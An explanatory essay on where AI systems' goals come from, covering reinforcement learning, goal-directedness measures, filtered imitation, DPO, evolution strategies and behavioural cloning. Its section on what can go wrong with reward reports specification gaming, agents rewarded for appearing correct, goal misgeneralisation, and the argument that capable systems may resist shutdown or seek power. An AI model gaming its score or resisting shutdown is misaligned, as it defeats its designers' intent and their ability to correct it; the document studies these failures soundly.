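# How AI systems can acquire goals and capabilities without reward-based training

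## What is a goal-directed AI system, and where can its goals come from?

A goal-directed AI system adjusts its behaviour as circumstances change so that it keeps bringing about a particular outcome. The idea is central to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, because a capable system that steers towards the wrong outcome can do more harm than one that fails. Much of the field's thinking developed around the idea that goals come from reward-based training, in which designers score what a system does and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Other methods also produce capable systems, including copying human behaviour, predicting text, and planning with a learned model of the world. In those systems the goal, if there is one, has a different origin and is often located in a different place.

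A kitchen robot might need to bring a cup of water to a person at the table without spilling. Its sensors detect where the cup is, how full it is, and what is in the way. Its policy, the rule for choosing an action in each situation, turns this information into a movement. The policy is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called weights. Training the robot means changing those weights.

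### How reward shapes a policy

In reinforcement learning (RL), the robot acts and receives a reward (a number that scores what it did), and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that it collects more reward in future. Nobody tells an RL program which actions to take. It has to discover which ones earn the most reward by trying them, as *Experience beats knowledge*, an NUS News report on the RL pioneer Richard Sutton, explains.

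Suppose the robot has only two actions, walking slowly and hurrying. Walking slowly delivers a full cup and earns a reward of 1, while hurrying spills the water and earns 0. The policy stores one preference number for each action, and both start at 0. The algorithm turns these preferences into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to each preference and dividing each result by the sum of the two, so each action starts with a probability of 0.5.

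On its first attempt the robot happens to walk slowly, and earns 1. A standard update rule, with a step size of 1, raises the preference for the chosen action by the reward times one minus that action's probability. It lowers the other preference by the reward times the other action's probability:

- slow: 0 + 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5
- hurry: 0 − 1 × 0.5 = −0.5

The probability of walking slowly rises from 0.50 to 0.73, and the probability of hurrying falls to 0.27. A second successful slow trip raises the probability of walking slowly to 0.82. If the robot had hurried on its first attempt, both probabilities would have stayed at 0.50, because the algorithm multiplies each change by the reward, which would have been 0. Practical systems usually subtract an average from the reward, so that a poor result makes an action less likely. Real tasks take many steps, so the algorithm uses the return,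 which is the total reward over a whole attempt.

The update makes some movements more likely in some situations, but it doesn't write the goal "bring the cup" into the robot. Any goal the trained policy ends up with is a by-product of many such changes. After training stops, the robot can keep walking slowly without reward.

### Having a goal and being describable as having one

A machine could deliver a cup to a table by replaying a fixed recording of movements: two metres forward, turn left, put the cup down. This works every time in an unchanged kitchen, but if there is a chair in the way, the machine walks into it. A goal-directed robot goes round the chair, and if someone moves the table, it takes the cup to the table's new place.

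*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) turns this kind of adaptation into a formal test. It defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit would set another price if its customers changed, but a rock that happens to fit a pipe would not grow if the pipe were wider. The paper's worked example is a mouse on ice, with cheese on its right 90% of the time and on its left otherwise. The mouse moves in the direction it chose 75% of the time and slips the opposite way the other 25%. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left with probability 0.30. If the experimenter reverses the odds for the cheese, and the mouse starts going left once it has learned of the change, then it had been choosing right because of the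 cheese.

An existing thermostat fails this test because it will not adjust if somebody swaps the heater for a cooler. Most trained RL policies also fail, since their weights no longer change. The training process does adapt, since it would have produced a different policy in a different environment. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. Passing the test is also a matter of degree. With a fixed policy, the kitchen robot can respond to a chair that its sensors detect, but if someone rewired its legs so that left became right, retraining might be the only fix.

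A much looser standard is that an observer can describe the system as having a goal. The observer treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) applied it to the lectern in the lecture room. If the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there, it should stay put, which it does. The prediction is correct but not useful, because everyone already knew the lectern would not move.

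Dennett held that a system has beliefs and desires if the intentional stance yields many reliable predictions of its behaviour, without requiring real goals hidden behind those predictions. Whether the stance succeeds is an objective fact. He still distinguished simple cases from rich ones. A plain thermostat's mechanism could just as well regulate the water in a tank. A thermostat with eyes, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying its own fuel would be hard to fit to any other task. It would also respond to changes in its surroundings, which brings Dennett's richer cases close to the adaptation test.

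### Measuring goal-directedness

Researchers have quantified both ideas. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) follow Dennett and measure how much better an observer predicts a system's actions by assuming a goal than by guessing at random. A mouse that moves towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, because the best goal-based prediction has an average log-probability of −0.50, against −0.69 for a coin toss. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always moves away from it, because the measure records how strongly behaviour depends on the outcome, regardless of direction.

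A robot may arrive with an empty cup because it is clumsy or because it is indifferent, so a useful measure also has to separate goals from skill. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) divide a model's improvement over random behaviour by the improvement it would achieve if it used its abilities fully. For example, a model scores 0.75 if it builds a 17 cm tower when random choices would produce 14 cm and its measured abilities would allow 18 cm. They tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on tasks with at most five blocks, and most scored below 1. The models typically measured the blocks too few times, although most could estimate a block's height reasonably well when that was the whole task. Encouraging prompts helped only somewhat. Newer systems have long since overtaken these models, so the definition will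 stay useful longer than the scores.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, examined both what an agent does and what its network represents while it acts. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, navigate text versions of grid mazes to a goal square. The share of its moves that were optimal fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids (7 by 7) to 78.7% on the largest (15 by 15). Because that decline could reflect ability alone, the researchers also reflected, rotated and transposed the grids and swapped the start with the goal, which kept the difficulty constant. Performance did not change by a statistically significant amount, as one would expect if the agent was tracking the goal rather than following a habit tied to a particular layout.

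When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves led towards it. On a grid with two equally short paths, one with a useless key on it, the agent collected the key in 67.3% of runs and reached the goal slightly less often than on the same grid without a key (71.4% against 75.5%). Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in the prompt. If they are right, two influences with different origins affected the agent's behaviour, and neither was a reward for finishing these mazes.

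They then trained small classifiers, called probes, to recover the agent's map of the grid from the network's internal activity. The stronger type of probe identified around 70% of squares correctly and on average placed the goal within two squares of its true position. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, an average of 57.9% were right on the recovered map, so many errors may come from an inaccurate map rather than a failure to pursue the goal. This evidence is correlational. Editing the internal activity changed the agent's behavior only when all layers were edited at once.

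*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Behaviour often fits several goals, and an observer must decide how coarsely to describe them. A robot that always brings the cup to the table may be trying to bring it to the person sitting there or to the table itself, and watching more ordinary deliveries won't show which. An observer can sometimes find out by changing the circumstances so that the possible goals would lead to different behaviour.

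### What can go wrong with reward

Specification gaming occurs when a system earns a high score in a way that its designers did not intend. Suppose the designers reward the kitchen robot for every trip that leaves the floor dry. The robot can earn the full reward by emptying the cup into the sink before it sets off, because the score doesn't measure whether the water is delivered. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) warns that training on feedback may reward language-model agents for appearing correct instead of completing the task.

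Even when the score is right, a system can misgeneralise, behaving as intended in training but pursuing something else in new situations. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges obstacles and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents kept their skill at dodging obstacles but did not pursue the intended goal, generally ignoring the coin and running to the end of the level.

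More varied training helps, though it is hard to guess how much variety a task needs. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that scattering coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. In a maze where the reward was cheese in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues had to spread the cheese over quite a large region before the agent stopped heading for the corner. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to predict how goals will generalise, using more than 100 training pipelines and testing each resulting agent in over 250 unfamiliar environments. It notes that researchers still know comparatively little about how a sequence of training stages shapes the final behaviour.

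Either failure becomes more serious if the system also pursues instrumental goals, which are goals sought because they help with many others. Gaining resources and staying switched on are examples. The kitchen robot needs a charged battery whether its goal is to deliver a cup, sweep the floor or fetch the post. Designers may therefore expect a capable system to resist being switched off even if they know nothing else about its goal. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) extends this reasoning to RL. Many different goals fit the same training rewards, and if training picks one of them at random, the agent is likely to get a goal for which seeking power is useful. Random selection is a strong assumption, however. Langosco and colleagues expect training to favour goals that are simpler or that offer more frequent feedback, and those goals might not give the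 agent the same incentive to seek power.

An agent can also come to pursue as a goal something that was only a means to reward in training. In another of their experiments, agents earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and keys were scarce in training. When there were more keys than chests, the agents routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, even though the extra keys gained them nothing.

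### Is reward enough?

In 2021 David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed that maximising reward is sufficient to account for intelligence and all its associated abilities. The slides *Reward 2022* (2022) present this alongside Sutton's older reward hypothesis, which concerns how to state goals rather than where abilities come from. It holds that people can express any goal or purpose as the maximisation of expected total reward. One example from the 2021 proposal is a kitchen robot that maximises cleanliness. To do this well, it would need perception, memory, motor control and even the social skill to persuade children to make less mess.

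The main objection is that a single number cannot represent conflicting aims. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) accept that maximising one number could produce knowledge, learning and imitation, but deny that it covers intelligence as a whole. They point out that animals balance hunger, thirst, pain and company without reducing them to one quantity. Silver and colleagues had already argued that a reward can be a weighted combination of objectives, but weighted sums are known to miss some compromises. If the robot's possible trips are scored for speed and dryness, a dash might earn 10 and 0, a crawl 0 and 10, and a steady walk 4 and 4. Whatever weights the designers choose, as long as they add up to one, the steady walk gets 4 and either the dash or the crawl gets at least 5, so the compromise that most people would want never wins.

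A designer could close this gap with a different formula, such as scoring each trip on the worse of its two marks. But a strict priority, such as "never trade any dryness for speed", generally can't be expressed as a single number when both quantities vary continuously. Vamplew and colleagues also consider the single-number approach unsafe and recommend that agents keep a separate reward for each objective.

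Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, criticises the cleanliness example. A robot could maximise cleanliness by destroying every source of mess, including the utensils, the pets and the family, so people have to supply constraints from outside. This is a sound point about safety, but it doesn't refute the claim about ability, since a robot that could do all that would be very capable. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) makes the more basic complaint that the thesis is too vague to test and that its supporters offer consistency with known facts where they need evidence.

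Even if the 2021 claim is true and reward is sufficient, reward may not be necessary, so the other routes remain possible.

### The routes to a goal

The robot's designers could record people carrying cups. Each recording is a demonstration, a sequence of situations and the actions that someone took in them. Imitation learning trains the policy to produce those actions, and its simplest form is behavioural cloning. The designers could instead use a language model to control the robot. A model trained only to predict text is called a base model, and it can produce many personas, which are characters with their own traits and aims. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen body of data, can make one of them the default.

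The robot could also try different movements, record where each one left the cup, and learn from these records how to move the cup to any of those places when asked. It could use similar records to build a world model, which predicts what an action will lead to in a given situation. It could then plan by predicting the results of several actions and choosing the one whose outcome ranks best by some measure, called an objective (or a cost, if lower is better). Designers could also look inside a system that already represents something like "the person has their water" and make that its goal. Some of these methods are similar to reward-based training, and researchers disagree about where the boundary is.

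| Route | What the system learns from | Where the goal is stored | Who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Reward for its own actions | In the policy's weights, mixed with its skills | Designers chose the reward; training determined what the policy pursues |
| Imitation learning | Demonstrations | In the policy's weights | The people who gave the demonstrations, and the designers who selected them |
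| Text prediction | Written text | In the weights, as many possible personas, and in the prompt | The writers of the text, then whoever prompts or fine-tunes the model |
| Own actions without reward | Records of actions and their results | In the request given to the policy | Whoever makes the request |
| Planning with a world model | Records of what followed from actions | In an objective, usually separate from the world model | Designers, who write it or infer it from people's behaviour |
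| Selection from learned concepts | Whatever the system was first trained on | In a link to one of its concepts | Designers, from what the system has already learned |

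## When does a training method count as using reward?

The designers of the kitchen robot could record it making a hundred trips, delete the recordings in which it spilled, and train it to imitate the rest. The robot never receives a reward, but somebody has judged each trip, and those judgements determine what it learns. It is hard to say whether this is imitation or reinforcement learning (RL). The same question arises for several of the main methods for training language models, and mathematical results have made it harder to answer by showing that methods with no explicit reward can optimize the same objective as RL.

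### Copying only the successful attempts

Suppose each trip scores 1 if the water arrives and 0 if it doesn't. RL tries to raise the average score, J, which is the robot's probability of success. Qin and Springenberg (2025) showed in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* that imitating only the successful trips raises a lower bound on J, a quantity J can never fall below. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025) write out the derivation in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*. The recordings come from an old policy, and training produces a new one. For each trip, let u be the new policy's probability of making that trip divided by the old policy's.

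- J equals the average of u × score over the old policy's trips. Multiplying by u corrects for the trips that the new policy would make more or less often.
- Any positive number u is at least 1 + log u (using the natural logarithm), so J is at least the average of (1 + log u) × score.
- Failed trips score 0 and drop out of this average.
- For the successful trips, log u is the log of the new probability minus the log of the old one, and training can't change the old one. The only part of the bound that training can raise is therefore the old success rate times the average log-probability that the new policy gives to the successful trips.

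Imitation learning maximises that average log-probability. If the old policy walked slowly half the time, and only slow trips succeed, the bound is 0.5 × (1 + log(p/0.5)), where p is the new probability of walking slowly. The bound equals the true success rate at p = 0.5, but it is only 0.70 at p = 0.75 and 0.85 at p = 1, so it becomes looser as the new policy moves away from the old one. Qin and Springenberg tighten it by giving some examples more weight than others.

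The connection is closer when a system learns from attempts it has just made. REINFORCE, the update rule used to teach the robot to walk slowly, doesn't change the weights after a failure that earns a reward of 0. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) proves that when rewards are 0 or 1, REINFORCE moves the weights in the same direction as imitating the successful attempts. If four out of ten attempts succeed, the REINFORCE step is four-tenths as long as the imitation step.

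They also had Qwen3 4B, a small open-weight language model, attempt 1,000 tasks in each of three kinds of planning puzzle. A program discarded the invalid plans, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the shortest valid plan for each task, then repeated the cycle. After five rounds, the model solved about three times as many tasks in two of the puzzles and five times as many in the third. On a block-stacking puzzle, most of the improvement depended on evaluating the plans. The number of solved tasks rose from 52 to 154 with filtering but only to 79 without it, even though the unfiltered version trained on 4,017 attempts instead of 356.

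The evaluator can also be human. People are more likely to publish a language model's output if it is correct or useful, and developers later train new models on text from the web. Corrêa and colleagues warn that these publishing choices amount to a reward that nobody designed and that could work against safety training.

Filtered imitation and RL can still weight tasks differently. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that REINFORCE raises the probability of a correct answer, averaged over questions. A common form of filtered imitation averages over the correct answers to each question separately, which raises approximately the average of the logarithm of that probability. Compared with REINFORCE, this multiplies the weight on each question by one divided by the model's success rate, which is 10 for a question it gets right 10%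 of the time and 1.1 for one it gets right 90% of the time. A flexible enough model would eventually answer every question correctly with either method, but it may learn them in a different order. Neither method can start if the model never produces a correct answer and nobody supplies one.

In practice, training only on correct answers can work about as well as reinforcement learning (RL). *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao et al., 2025) found it competitive with standard RL algorithms, including GRPO, which scores each answer relative to other answers to the same question.

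Even imitation with no filtering can be written as RL. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) does this by assigning a reward of 1 for reproducing the expert's answer exactly and 0 for anything else, then dividing that reward by the model's probability of giving the expert's answer. The paper uses this only for theoretical analysis. If being expressible this way made a method reward-based, all imitation would count, and the term would no longer distinguish imitation from RL.

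### Staying close to the starting model

Researchers have also redescribed RL as something else. A language model trained purely for reward does best by giving the highest-scoring response every time, however good the alternatives are. To prevent this collapse, developers usually subtract from the reward a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The penalty is a constant, beta, times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the new model's responses.

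Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain that this objective has an exact solution:

new probability = old probability × exp(reward / beta) / Z

Here Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Because the reward equals beta × log exp(reward / beta), the reward and the penalty combine into a constant minus beta times the KL divergence between the new model and this solution. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so this solution is the best the model can do.

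Suppose a model gives a curt answer with probability 0.9 and a helpful one with probability 0.1. The curt answer has a reward of 0, the helpful one has a reward of 1, and beta is 0.5. Multiplying each probability by exp(reward / beta) gives 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for the curt answer and 0.1 × 7.39 ≈ 0.739 for the helpful one. Dividing each product by their sum gives new probabilities of about 0.55 and 0.45. After the penalty, this mixture scores 0.25, compared with 0.10 for leaving the model unchanged and −0.15 for always giving the helpful answer.

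A Bayesian update uses the same arithmetic. Someone who assigns two hypotheses probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, then sees evidence 7.39 times as likely under the second, should update to 0.55 and 0.45. Korbak and colleagues interpret the starting model as the initial beliefs and the reward as the evidence. They therefore argue that RL is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. Maximising reward without the penalty degrades the model, while other methods of approaching a target distribution work well and are not equivalent to RL.

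Developers can reach the same probabilities without training the model. They let the original model answer, keep every helpful answer, keep each curt one with probability 1/7.39, and ask again whenever they discard one. Of the answers users see, 55% are then curt and 45% are helpful.

The Bayesian result describes the end point of ideal training, which real training may not reach. Developers can also limit drift by stopping early, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) doubts that the exact result holds then. It also cites evidence that an explicit penalty on drift increases the measured reward for a given amount of drift, but not the true reward. The Bayesian description treats the reward as evidence, but that evidence can be unreliable. If the reward favours flattery, the update makes flattery more likely.

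### Learning from preferred and rejected answers

Rewards for language models often come from people who compare two answers and choose the better one. In RL from human feedback, developers train a reward model to predict these choices, then use RL to train the language model to score higher, with a penalty for drifting from the original model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, usually called DPO, that needs neither a separate reward model nor an RL loop.

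DPO rearranges the solution above to show that the reward for an answer equals beta × log(new probability / old probability), plus an amount that is the same for every answer to a given question. A fine-tuned model's probabilities therefore imply a reward. In the example, the helpful answer gets 0.5 × log(0.45 / 0.1), or 0.75, and the curt one gets 0.5 × log(0.55 / 0.9), or −0.25. The difference is 1, the same as between the original rewards.

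In the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of preferences, a person picks the answer with the higher reward with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d is the difference in reward. For a difference of 1, this is 0.73. DPO adjusts the language model until the preferences implied by its probabilities best fit people's recorded choices. If people choose the helpful answer 73% of the time, DPO and penalised RL have the same solution, 0.55 and 0.45. Each update makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the change is largest where the implied rewards rank the two in the wrong order. The language model doesn't have to generate new answers during training.

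Models trained without a separate reward model can still exploit a flawed score. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two similar methods, and had GPT-4 judge the summaries. As they let the models drift further from the starting model, quality rose and then fell, much as it does in RL from human feedback. With the loosest limits on drift, quality peaked after a quarter of the training data. Earlier work had found that DPO exploits people's preference for longer answers, and the smallest models in these experiments relied on length the most. Correcting for length did not stop the decline.

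### Why the same target can produce different systems

Methods that are equivalent in this sense would reach the same result if they worked perfectly, but they can still differ in how they search, what data they learn from and which flaws in the score they exploit.

Filtered imitation and DPO can learn from a fixed collection of answers, whereas RL normally keeps collecting new attempts from the current policy. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) points out that training without negative examples tends to keep a model near the source of its data, which limits its progress until it generates more data. *A Pinch of SFT, A Dash of RL* (2026) says that imitation can't directly reward a successful behaviour that is missing from the demonstrations.

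Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proved in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that, under ideal conditions, direct preference training and RL with a learned reward model have the same best policies. In practice, the RL version usually does better. They tested several explanations and found the most support for one that relies on many tasks being easier to judge than to perform. A reward model can learn a simple standard from preference comparisons, and RL then only has to consider policies that score well by that standard.

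Evolution strategies count as using reward because they use a score to make well-scored behaviour more likely. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) made 30 copies of a language model and added different random noise to the weights of each. It scored the copies' answers, then moved the original weights towards the noise that had scored above average and away from the rest. The paper's subtitle describes this as "beyond reinforcement learning", but the method aims to maximise the same expected reward as GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm.

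On a puzzle that involves combining numbers to reach a target, evolution raised the smallest model's accuracy from 0.1% to 14.4%, while neither of the two RL algorithms got it above 0.5%. RL had almost no correct answers to reinforce, but random changes to the weights could still produce a better model to build on.

In another experiment, Qiu and colleagues rewarded a model only for keeping its answers close in length to the shortest correct ones. With little or no penalty for drifting from the original model, GRPO sometimes taught it to produce a few meaningless symbols. Evolution earned similar scores without a penalty and did not produce this behaviour. They hypothesise that evolution favours weights whose near neighbours also score well, and that noise would break a trick that depends on precise weights. The comparison covers only one model and one simple score.

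Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, found that GRPO brought larger average gains when a model had one attempt at a question, while evolution strategies did better with 16 or 32 attempts. In 15 of 18 comparisons in the easier of their two settings, the model was less likely to find a correct answer within 16 or 32 attempts after GRPO than before it. GRPO tends to concentrate probability on fewer kinds of answer, so the model can stop finding correct solutions it used to find occasionally.

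### Three questions to ask instead

Constitutional training is also hard to classify, because its designers state a goal in words but convey it to the model through reward. They write a rule for good answers, a language model judges which of two answers follows it better, and they use RL to train a model on those judgements. The trained model may learn to satisfy the judge's interpretation of the rule, including the judge's mistakes. If the designers put the rule in the prompt instead, the model could consult it while answering.

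Three questions are more informative than whether a method counts as using reward: who supplies the evaluation, whether it is applied during training or at run time, and whether the system itself uses it to choose actions.

| Method | Who supplies the evaluation? | When does it act? | Does the system choose actions by it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying all demonstrations | Nobody scores them, though someone chooses whom to copy | Before training, in choosing the data | Only if it has learned the demonstrators' standards |
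| Copying successes | Whoever or whatever filters the attempts | In training | Not necessarily |
| DPO | People who compare answers | In training | Not necessarily |
| Evolution strategies | The designers' scoring program | In training | Not necessarily |
| Constitutional training through RL | The authors of the rule and the model that applies it | In training | Not necessarily |
| Filtering a model's answers | Whoever sets up the filter | At run time | The model doesn't, but the model and filter together do |
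| Planning with an objective | Usually the designers | At run time | Yes |

Knowing who supplies the evaluation helps designers find its flaws, such as people's preference for long answers. A model that copies a reward-trained model can also indirectly inherit the effects of scores that only the original received.

How designers can correct an evaluation depends on whether it acts during training or at run time. An evaluation used in training affects the model's weights, so correcting a mistake means training again. Designers can change a run-time filter between answers, but anyone who removes it gets back the original model, which is curt 90% of the time.

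A system's errors appear differently depending on whether it uses the evaluation to choose its actions. The CoinRun agents generally ignored the coin that had earned them reward, so the designers' score did not guide their choices. A planner, by contrast, uses its objective to compare predicted outcomes, so if the objective omits something important, the planner can find new ways to exploit the omission with each decision. A policy that takes a desired return as part of its input is a borderline case, because that return influences its actions even if the policy never compares their results.

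## How far can a system get by copying behaviour?

Behavioural cloning trains a policy to repeat the actions in demonstrations, so nobody has to score its attempts. This has produced robots that fold laundry and chess programs that play better than any of the players they learned from. But a cloned policy can fail in situations the demonstrations don't cover, or because it has learned the right action for the wrong reason.

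### What behavioural cloning optimises

Each step of a demonstration pairs a situation, s, with the demonstrator's action, a. Behavioural cloning adjusts the policy's weights to make this quantity, called the loss, as small as possible:

loss = −(sum over all pairs of log(probability the policy gives to a in s))

The loss is zero only if the policy gives every recorded action a probability of 1. Suppose a recording has two steps, and the policy gives the demonstrator's actions probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5. The loss is −ln 0.8 − ln 0.5, or about 0.92. If training raises the second probability to 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.33. For continuous movements, such as changes in a joint's angle, designers can instead penalise the squared distance between the recorded movement and the policy's.

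The formula doesn't account for outcomes. A wrong movement in the middle of an empty floor adds as much to the loss as an equally improbable one at the edge of the table, where it would drop the cup. The formula also covers only the situations the demonstrators encountered.

### How small mistakes compound

Suppose the robot drifts a few centimetres left of the path people took. If nobody drifted there during the recordings, no demonstration shows how to get back, so the robot's next movement is more likely to be wrong and may take it further from anything in the recordings. A car that drifts towards the kerb has the same problem.

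The classic analysis assumes that the copier makes a mistake with probability ε at each step, as long as it is in situations that the demonstrators visited. In the worst case, a mistake ruins its own step and every later one. Over a task of T steps, the expected number of bad steps is then at most ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1), which is about half of εT². The bound is usually stated without the half, as εT². With an error rate of 0.001, this is 10 bad steps for a 100-step task. For a 1,000-step task it is 1,000, so the bound allows every step to be bad.

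Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). The learner attempts the task, and an expert gives the right action for each situation it reached. The designers add these answers to the earlier data, train a new policy on all of it, and repeat. If the kitchen robot drifted to the left, a person would tell it how to steer back, which was missing from the earlier data. *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) explains that the expert and the learner can share control during data collection, with the expert choosing a proportion of the actions.

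If the expert could recover from any single mistake after losing about one step, the bound falls to εT, where ε is now the error rate in the situations that the learner itself reaches. Here that is 0.001 × 100 = 0.1, or one bad step in every ten trips. Recovery matters as much as the expert's help, because if a mistake can lose μ steps, the bound is μεT. A spill can't be undone, and if it ruins all 100 steps, the bound is 10 again.

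Ross, Gordon and Bagnell tested DAgger on steering in the racing game Super Tux Kart, with a human expert, and on Super Mario Bros., with a near-optimal planning program as the expert. It outperformed earlier methods on both. Its main drawback is that it needs an expert throughout training.

### When longer tasks need not be so much harder

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that plain cloning is not, in general, fundamentally worse than learning with an expert's corrections, although these bounds had suggested otherwise for more than a decade. Their analysis covers cloning with the logarithmic loss given above, which is already standard in practice.

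Foster and colleagues compare whole trips instead of single steps. Let ρ be the probability that the robot disagrees with the expert at least once during a trip. If the expert always takes the same action in the same situation, the two behave identically until their first disagreement, so ρ is the same whichever of them is in control. On average, the robot scores at most ρ × R less than the expert, where R is the highest possible total score. Mistakes spread thinly over many trips would do the most damage, but longer demonstrations also provide more chances to expose them during training. Foster and colleagues prove that the upper limit on ρ depends on the number of demonstrations and the variety of policies under consideration, not directly on the trip length T.

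With n demonstrations and N candidate policies, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

loss of score ≤ 8 × R × log(2N/δ) / n

For 1,000 candidate policies, 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is 10.6. If each of 100 steps can earn 1 point, R is 100 and the robot loses at most 0.85 points. Doubling the length of the trip doubles this limit, whereas under the older analysis it would quadruple. If the robot can earn only 1 point, for delivering the water, R stays at 1 and the limit doesn't depend on the length of the trip.

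The result depends on several conditions. One of the candidate policies must match the expert's exactly, which may be impossible if the robot's cameras miss something the person can see. The policy must also reuse its weights from step to step, as neural networks normally do. If it learns each step separately, the T² penalty can return, and DAgger can still help. The expert must also be consistent. If the expert's actions vary in the same situation, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with T² in the worst case, but only in proportion to T if mistakes are recoverable in a suitable sense.

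Where the conditions hold, Foster and colleagues prove that no method, including one with expert corrections, can do better than cloning on every problem of this kind. They also trained copies of RL-trained experts on a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider. After they adjusted scores for task length, the gap between the copies and the experts was no larger on longer tasks, and in BeamRider it shrank slightly. People are less consistent than these experts and see the world differently from a robot. Foster and colleagues expect that the instability of cloning and the benefits of expert correction are real in practice, and that current theory is too coarse to explain them.

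### Learning the wrong cue

A system that copies behaviour can predict the recorded actions almost perfectly and still fail when it acts. In the driving example from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), two networks learn from the same recordings of a human driver. The first gets images of the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The second gets the same images with the dashboard covered. Both match the recordings well, but only the second drives well, even though it has less information. The first has learned to brake when the light is on, but on the road the light stays off until the network brakes, so it doesn't start braking.

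Causal confusion occurs when a policy relies on something that accompanies the expert's action without causing it. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes the typical sign as low loss on recorded data but poor performance once the policy is in control.

The misleading cue is often the copier's own previous action. Suppose a one-minute recording contains 600 moments, and the driver switches between braking and not braking six times. A policy that always repeats the previous action is right 99% of the time, but if it starts without braking, it never brakes. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem and treats it as a widespread form of causal confusion. A closely related failure occurs when the policy knows the car's speed. Stopped cars in the recordings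 usually stay stopped for the next moment, so the policy learns to stay stopped too.

One way to find the real cause is to let the policy act and see which cues matter. The 2019 work trained policies that relied on different combinations of cues, then tested them in the environment. It found evidence of causal confusion in natural imitation tasks but validated the solution only in simpler, artificial ones. Pfrommer and colleagues instead vary the starting situation to identify misleading inputs, then hide those inputs from the policy. Their method doesn't need further help from the expert, but they tested it on only two simple control tasks, balancing a pole and moving an arm to a target.

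Researchers still have no general solution. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes robot policies that tie their actions to a particular camera angle and ignore the instruction. It notes that each form of the problem has needed its own fix or expensive expert corrections, and that nobody has shown that a fix for one form works on another. More data may not help either. In the design the paper analyses, part of the network can reproduce a term in its training target exactly by copying an input. This shortcut solves the training problem perfectly, so further recordings can't remove it.

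### How a copier can beat its teachers

If many weak chess players face the same position, they may make different mistakes, while their good moves are more likely to coincide. Suppose 40% of them find the best move and 15% choose each of four bad ones. A system that copies them perfectly, choosing moves with these probabilities, finds the best move 40% of the time, while one that always chooses their most common move finds it every time.

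Designers can move between these extremes with a setting called temperature. The program raises each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. At 0.5, the best move's probability rises from 40% to 64%, and at 0.1 it is above 99.9%. Lowering the temperature cancels individual errors but strengthens shared ones. If 60% of the players fall for the same trap, a copier at low temperature will fall for it almost every time.

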